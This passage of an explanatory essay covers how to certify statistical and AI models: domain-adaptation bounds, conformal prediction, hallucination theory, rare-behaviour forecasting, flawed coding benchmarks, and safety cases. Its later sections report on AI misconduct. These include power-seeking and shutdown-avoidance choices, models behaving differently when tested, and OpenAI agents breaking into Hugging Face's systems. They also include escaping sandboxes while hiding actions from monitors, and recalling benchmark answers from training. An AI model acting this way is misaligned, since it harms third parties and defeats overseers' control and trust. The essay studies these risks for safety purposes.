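
error at the new hospital ≤ error at the old hospitals + discrepancy + λ

For each pair of rules in the hypothesis class, we measure how often the two rules disagree about patients at the old hospitals and how often they disagree about patients at the new one. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of error rates at the old hospitals and the new one that a single rule can achieve.

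The proof compares our rule with the best shared rule, the one that achieves this lowest total. The two rules can disagree at the old hospitals only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Their rate of disagreement at the new hospital is higher by at most the discrepancy. Our rule is wrong at the new hospital only if it disagrees with the best shared rule or if that rule is also wrong. Adding these up gives the formula.

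If a model's error is 5 per cent at the old hospitals, the discrepancy is 3 per cent and λ is 2 per cent, the model's error at the new hospital is at most 10 per cent. If λ is 40 per cent because the new hospital defines sepsis differently, the limit is 48 per cent, and making the two sets of patients look more alike doesn't help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports theorems showing that neither a small λ nor a small discrepancy is enough on its own, even if the correct diagnosis for a given set of measurements stays the same. A hospital can in principle estimate the discrepancy from records without diagnoses, but it needs some diagnoses of its own to estimate λ.

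### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to report how uncertain a prediction is. Conformal prediction turns any program's prediction into a range, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For example, doctors could ask for a range for a patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis, that contains the true value 90 per cent of the time.

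1. They take 99 patients whose results they know and whom the program did not learn from. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, they calculate a score, here the distance between the predicted and the measured lactate.
3. They sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.8 units.
4. For a new patient, they report the prediction plus or minus 0.8. If the program predicts 2.1, the range is 1.3 to 2.9.

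The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption in de Finetti's theorem that order doesn't matter. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we rank it with the other 99. The range contains the true value if that score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. This holds even if the program predicts very badly, but then the scores will be large and the range wide.

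This guarantee is an average over patients. If the range is right for 95 per cent of the 800 ordinary patients in a ward and for 70 per cent of the 200 with cancer, it is right for 90 per cent overall, and a cancer patient who hears "90 per cent" would be misled. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for each individual are impossible without assumptions about the source of the data. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), when features such as temperature vary continuously, a method that had such guarantees for every source would have to give trivial ranges. This is because no calibration patient has exactly the same measurements as the new one, so the data cannot rule out any result for someone exactly like her.

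Doctors can get a guarantee for cancer patients as a group by calibrating on cancer patients alone. They need at least nine of them for a 90 per cent target, because with eight, even the largest score gives a probability of only 8/9.

The 90 per cent figure is also an average over possible calibration samples. If the patients are i.i.d., a hospital with 99 calibration cases has about a 6 per cent chance of getting a range that is right for fewer than 85 per cent of its future patients.

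Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the mix of patients changes but the relation between measurements and outcomes stays the same, statisticians can give more weight to the calibration patients who resemble the new ones. To do this, they must know or accurately estimate how much more or less common each kind of patient has become.

### Adjusting the range after each mistake

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop these assumptions for predictions that people make one after another. Their method adjusts the target after each outcome. If a is the share of misses we want and aₜ is the setting for prediction number t, the next setting is

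aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use a = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss then lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes the next range wider or leaves it the same, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

If the setting falls below 0, the method reports an infinite range, which cannot miss, and if it rises above 1, the method reports an empty range, which must miss. The setting can therefore never go far outside the interval from 0 to 1, so over many predictions there must be about nine successes for every miss. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from 10 per cent by at most 181/T. For 10,000 predictions, the share must be between about 8 and 12 per cent. For 1,000 predictions, it is only guaranteed to be below about 28 per cent.

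Like Schurz's guarantee for forecasters, this one holds on every sequence. Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 shares. It did well on all 12, but the ordinary method's success rate moved far from 90 per cent for some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee on its own is weak, though. Someone who reports an infinite range nine times and an empty one the tenth time is also right exactly 90 per cent of the time on any sequence, without knowing anything. After a sudden change, the adaptive method may likewise report ranges too wide to use. From a setting of 0.1, 23 misses in a row would make the range infinite. All 23 could be patients in the same week, and the guarantee would not protect them because it covers only the long-run average.

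The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. A share's volatility is known by the next day, but a hospital may take days to establish whether a patient had sepsis, and treatment may have changed the outcome by then.

### Learning when to decline

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learning method refuse. It receives labelled cases from the old source and unlabelled cases from the new one. It then either declines, or accepts and supplies a rule for the new cases. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability:

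- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the rule's error on the new source is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a method could satisfy the first by always declining.

A simple example shows how such a method can work. Suppose patients have sepsis exactly when their lactate exceeds some unknown cutoff, which is the same everywhere. In the training data, everyone at or below 2.9 was free of sepsis and everyone at or above 3.1 had it, so the cutoff lies between these values. Every cutoff in this range gives the same diagnosis to a patient outside it. The method counts how many of 1,000 undiagnosed patients at a new hospital fall within the range. If there are 3, it can accept, because any remaining cutoff is wrong about at most 3 of the 1,000. If there are 200, it declines. It would also have declined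 at the cancer hospital, because rules that fit the training data disagreed about nearly all the patients there.

This calculation becomes harder with many measurements. Much of the research concerns halfspaces, which are rules that multiply each measurement by a weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total exceeds a cutoff. The first Epic model, with a fixed alert threshold, was a halfspace. For some classes of rules, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan instead compare the averages of the measurements, of the products of pairs of measurements, and so on. They accept if these averages are close enough at the two sources.

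Their method makes no assumption about the mix of new patients, but the proofs rely on other assumptions. In the simplest version, some rule in the class must be right about every patient at both hospitals. If none is, the bound on error grows with λ, and they prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose the new hospital has the same kinds of patient but defines sepsis differently. The method uses no diagnoses from that hospital, so it cannot detect the difference and may accept a rule that is often wrong. The different sepsis definitions behind Epic's and Michigan's results are a shift of this kind.

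The fast methods also require training data with a known, simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. Hospital records, which have missing values and yes-or-no entries, don't meet this requirement. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that fast methods need some such assumption even for halfspaces, unless computer scientists can solve a learning problem that has been open for decades. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to a larger class of rules, which includes some neural networks, again with restrictions on the training data.

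Declining for a whole hospital is a blunt response if only its cancer patients are unusual. A related approach declines for individual patients instead. Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that when nothing is assumed about the training data, a fast method for declining whole hospitals can be converted into a fast one for declining single patients. They also give a fast method for halfspaces that needs no assumption about either source of patients, as long as the learner can get the correct label for any case it chooses. Someone would then have to say whether an invented patient with a given set of measurements has sepsis, which doctors often find hard even with real patients.

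A hospital that can diagnose a sample of its own patients can use an ordinary held-out test instead of these theorems. The 2026 study of four health systems recommends such local checks. To estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of sepsis cases that a model catches, a hospital needs about 370 patients with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in only about 3 per cent of the study's encounters, so finding that many patients would take records of about 11,000 encounters. The hospital would have to repeat the check after a major change in its patients or its records.

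## Language models: how far their factual beliefs and behaviour can be certified

A hospital can check a sepsis model on its own patients because the model answers one question and doctors can usually establish the right answer afterwards. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. People ask such models about medicine, law, birthdays and much else, so no single sample of questions represents all their uses. Companies also let them take actions, such as changing and running computer programs. A user may therefore want separate certificates for a model's statements and its actions.

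### Stable answers and probabilities

We can judge a language model's reliability without deciding whether it has beliefs in the full human sense, if it gives a stable answer to a question and assigns that answer a probability.

Some answers fail the first condition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, so it evidently had no belief about this birthday. Stable answers can also be wrong. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells out the word and correctly counts one.

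The probabilities are useful if they are calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days she gives a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other figure. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that calibration is a minimal requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

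Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then adjust its behaviour, partly by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after the later training. These results cover only questions with a few fixed options, so they can't certify the probabilities of a 2026 model that writes its own answers. An auditor could test such a model on fresh questions, but would have to repeat the test for users who ask different kinds of question.

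### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A plausible but false statement by a language model is commonly called a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule, rather than facts such as 572 being less than 120,523.

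The proof uses an estimation method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, drawn independently from the same source, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random and look for the same person among the other 999, there is a 20 per cent chance that we won't find them. The removed statement came from the same source as any new one, so we can expect about 20 per cent of new birthday statements to be about people whose birthdays are not in the text.

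A model that predicts new text well must therefore give about 20 per cent of its probability to birthday statements about such people. Nothing in the training text favours one date over another, so the model can do no better than spread that probability over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Almost 20 per cent of the birthday statements it writes will be false. This is a share of statements rather than of people. Einstein's birthday may appear thousands of times, and models seldom get it wrong.

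Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If each question has w wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, and δ measures miscalibration. For 100 million examples about birthdays, with s at 20 per cent, the bound is about 18 per cent minus δ. For 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that, with 100 million examples, would probably make at most about 20.1 per cent errors, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

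δ is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/w and how often those answers occur in text from the training source. Suppose a model only repeats birthday statements from its training text. It makes no errors, but those statements make up all of its output and only about 80 per cent of new text. Its δ is therefore about 20 percentage points, and the bound falls to zero. Pretraining normally makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better if all the probabilities above 1/w were scaled up or down together.

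The newer proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. We mix equal numbers of true statements from the training source and random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/w. This can go wrong in two ways:

- A false statement passes. The model then gives it a probability above 1/w, so it will sometimes write that statement.
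- A true statement fails. The model gives it too little probability, and if the model is calibrated, most of the missing probability must be on false statements, because they greatly outnumber the true ones.

Adding both kinds of mistake shows that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its misclassification rate. In the birthday example, the 20 per cent of true statements that concern unfamiliar people are all misclassified. True statements are half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 10 per cent, and at least about 20 per cent of the model's statements must be false.

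The same reasoning gives different figures for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about what somebody ate for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunches. Titles of research articles usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. When models do invent titles, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity to store them. Better models may avoid such errors, just as DeepSeek-R1 avoids the mistake about the letter D.

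*Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in the original result is any statement the source of the documents can produce, whether or not it is true. If that source is Wikipedia, an error in one of its articles counts as a fact, while a real birthday that Wikipedia would never include counts as a hallucination. Even a model with no hallucinations in this sense would be certified only to agree with Wikipedia.

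### Letting a model say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. An engineer could build a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated as a predictor of text, since in documents people rarely write "I don't know" after a question. The bound therefore applies to models straight after pretraining. Developers can reduce errors below it by giving up some calibration in later training.

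Models still guess after this later training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

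They propose specifying in each question the confidence, t, that the model must have before it answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. With t at 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If the model has a 95 per cent chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points. If it has an 80 per cent chance, its expected score is −1 point.

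An auditor could then check whether at least 90 per cent of answers given under this instruction are correct. Such a conditional certificate would be useful because users need an upper limit on errors, and the lower bound shows only that some models must make many. Access to a search engine also reduces errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

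The lower bound has little direct bearing on a finished model, because nobody knows how far later training has moved the model from calibration. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that cleaner training text alone cannot prevent false statements about arbitrary facts.

### Detecting false statements automatically

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program can detect if a language model produces falsehoods. Their detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model could produce a given statement. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer. They prove that this is possible only if a learner could identify exactly which statements are true from the same examples,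 which Gold's theorem rules out for most collections of candidate sets of true statements.

Suppose a language model generates the statement that a star has planets for every star in an endless catalogue. Suppose also that either all the stars have planets or only the first few do. True statements about the first few stars fit both possibilities, so they never show whether the model's statements about the rest are false. As in Gold's proof, someone who chooses the order of the examples can prevent the detector from settling on the right answer.

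Karbasi and colleagues show that with labelled errors, the task becomes possible for every collection of the kind they study, provided that experts eventually label every statement true or false. The detector can then answer "no errors" until it finds a statement that the experts labelled false and the model can produce. One counterexample can therefore refute the claim "this model never states a falsehood", just as one can refute "all swans are white", but no finite number of labels can verify it. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training with human feedback, which supplies examples of bad answers.

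The theorem concerns whether a model ever produces falsehoods. We already know that most real models do, because Kalai and Vempala observe that any model that gives every string of text some probability will sometimes produce one. Most users want to know which answers are false, and would accept a detector that is sometimes mistaken. According to Karbasi and colleagues, one such detector, SelfCheckGPT, asks a model the same question repeatedly and flags answers that vary. This would catch the invented birthdays but could miss an error that the model repeats every time. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a detector on a language model's internal states, using sentences that people had labelled true or false, and it did much better than detectors based on the model's probabilities. Such detectors can be tested on held-out answers like any other classifier, but the resulting certificate no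 longer holds if the questions change.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even a very low rate of harmful behaviour may be too high. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 queries to a model and none produces a dangerous reply. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. But deployed models may receive billions of queries a day, and a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3 million dangerous replies per billion queries.

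Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information from each query. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They use the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A request for instructions to make a poison may get a refusal on nearly every attempt and still have a one-in-a-million chance of success. Their method has four steps:

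1. Take a sample of queries and measure the chance p that each one produces the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each chance into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the most dangerous query in a much larger sample.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a chance of succeeding above e⁻¹⁶, or about one in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above e⁻⁸, or about one in 3,000. The exponent has halved while the sample grew tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about e⁻⁴, or 2 per cent, and the worst of 100,000 about e⁻², or 14 per cent. The developer can thus learn of a serious weakness from 1,000 queries that almost never succeed. This extrapolation comes from extreme-value theory, which engineers also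 use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating many replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

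The researchers also studied whether a company's instructions to the model, such as to act as a health assistant, could make it choose actions that increase its own power or prevent people from switching it off. They generated 100,000 such instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the smaller sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently when it can act freely than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

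A developer who looks only at the worst query can miss risk that is spread across many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also estimate this total risk, and their estimates are off by a factor of about 20 on average when they start from 1,000 queries.

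All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. Developers can get closer to this by using records of earlier use, but attackers change their methods when an attack fails. The method also extends a line based on ten queries, and the trend need not stay straight. The researchers checked it only on samples up to about a thousand times as large as the original, so a forecast for billions of queries goes well beyond their evidence. Such a forecast is a better guide than an unbroken run of refusals, but it is not a firm upper limit.

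### When the test is at fault

Even a large and representative test certifies only what its scoring measures. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, became a standard measure of how well language models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug in an open-source program. The model writes a fix, which is accepted if the program then passes tests the model has not seen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the faulty problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a specific function name that the task never mentioned. In another 26, the tests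 checked for features that the task description did not include.

These faults make models look worse than they are. A programmer who solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. But the problems and their solutions are public, which makes models look better than they are. The auditors found that all the leading models they tested could reproduce parts of some of them from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case it mentioned, in its written reasoning, a later version of the software that introduced the feature the hidden tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the independent research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

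OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best models pass 80.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be both broken and passed. Some tests, for instance, are too weak and accept incomplete fixes. A confidence bound would not reveal these faults, because it accounts for chance in the choice of problems but does not account for errors in the scores.

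A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in use. Tests can also omit the conditions in which a model fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a new model for long tasks saw kinds of failure that the tests before its release had missed.

### Safety cases

Because no single test is enough, some developers have started to adopt safety cases, a practice from other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is a conditional certificate with its assumptions written out. For a reactor's emergency shutdown program, its developers might cite 30,000 simulated demands without a failure,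 and they would have to defend the assumption that real emergencies resemble the simulated ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training by trial and reward on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

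Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. These changes followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in sandboxes, which are closed environments without live internet access, and uses other programs to monitor them. It says it cannot yet rely fully on alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, to prevent harm.

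Layers of protection may fail together, as two versions of aircraft software may. A model able to escape the sandbox may also be better at hiding its actions from the monitor, so a safety case cannot simply multiply the two failure rates. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its plan to cheat than when it leaves the plan out.

OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. Repeated failures to escape are good evidence about those models in those sandboxes, but a stronger model may find a way out that they missed. The case also has to change when a company releases the model, because a customer's computer is usually connected to the internet, so the developer can no longer cite a closed network as protection.
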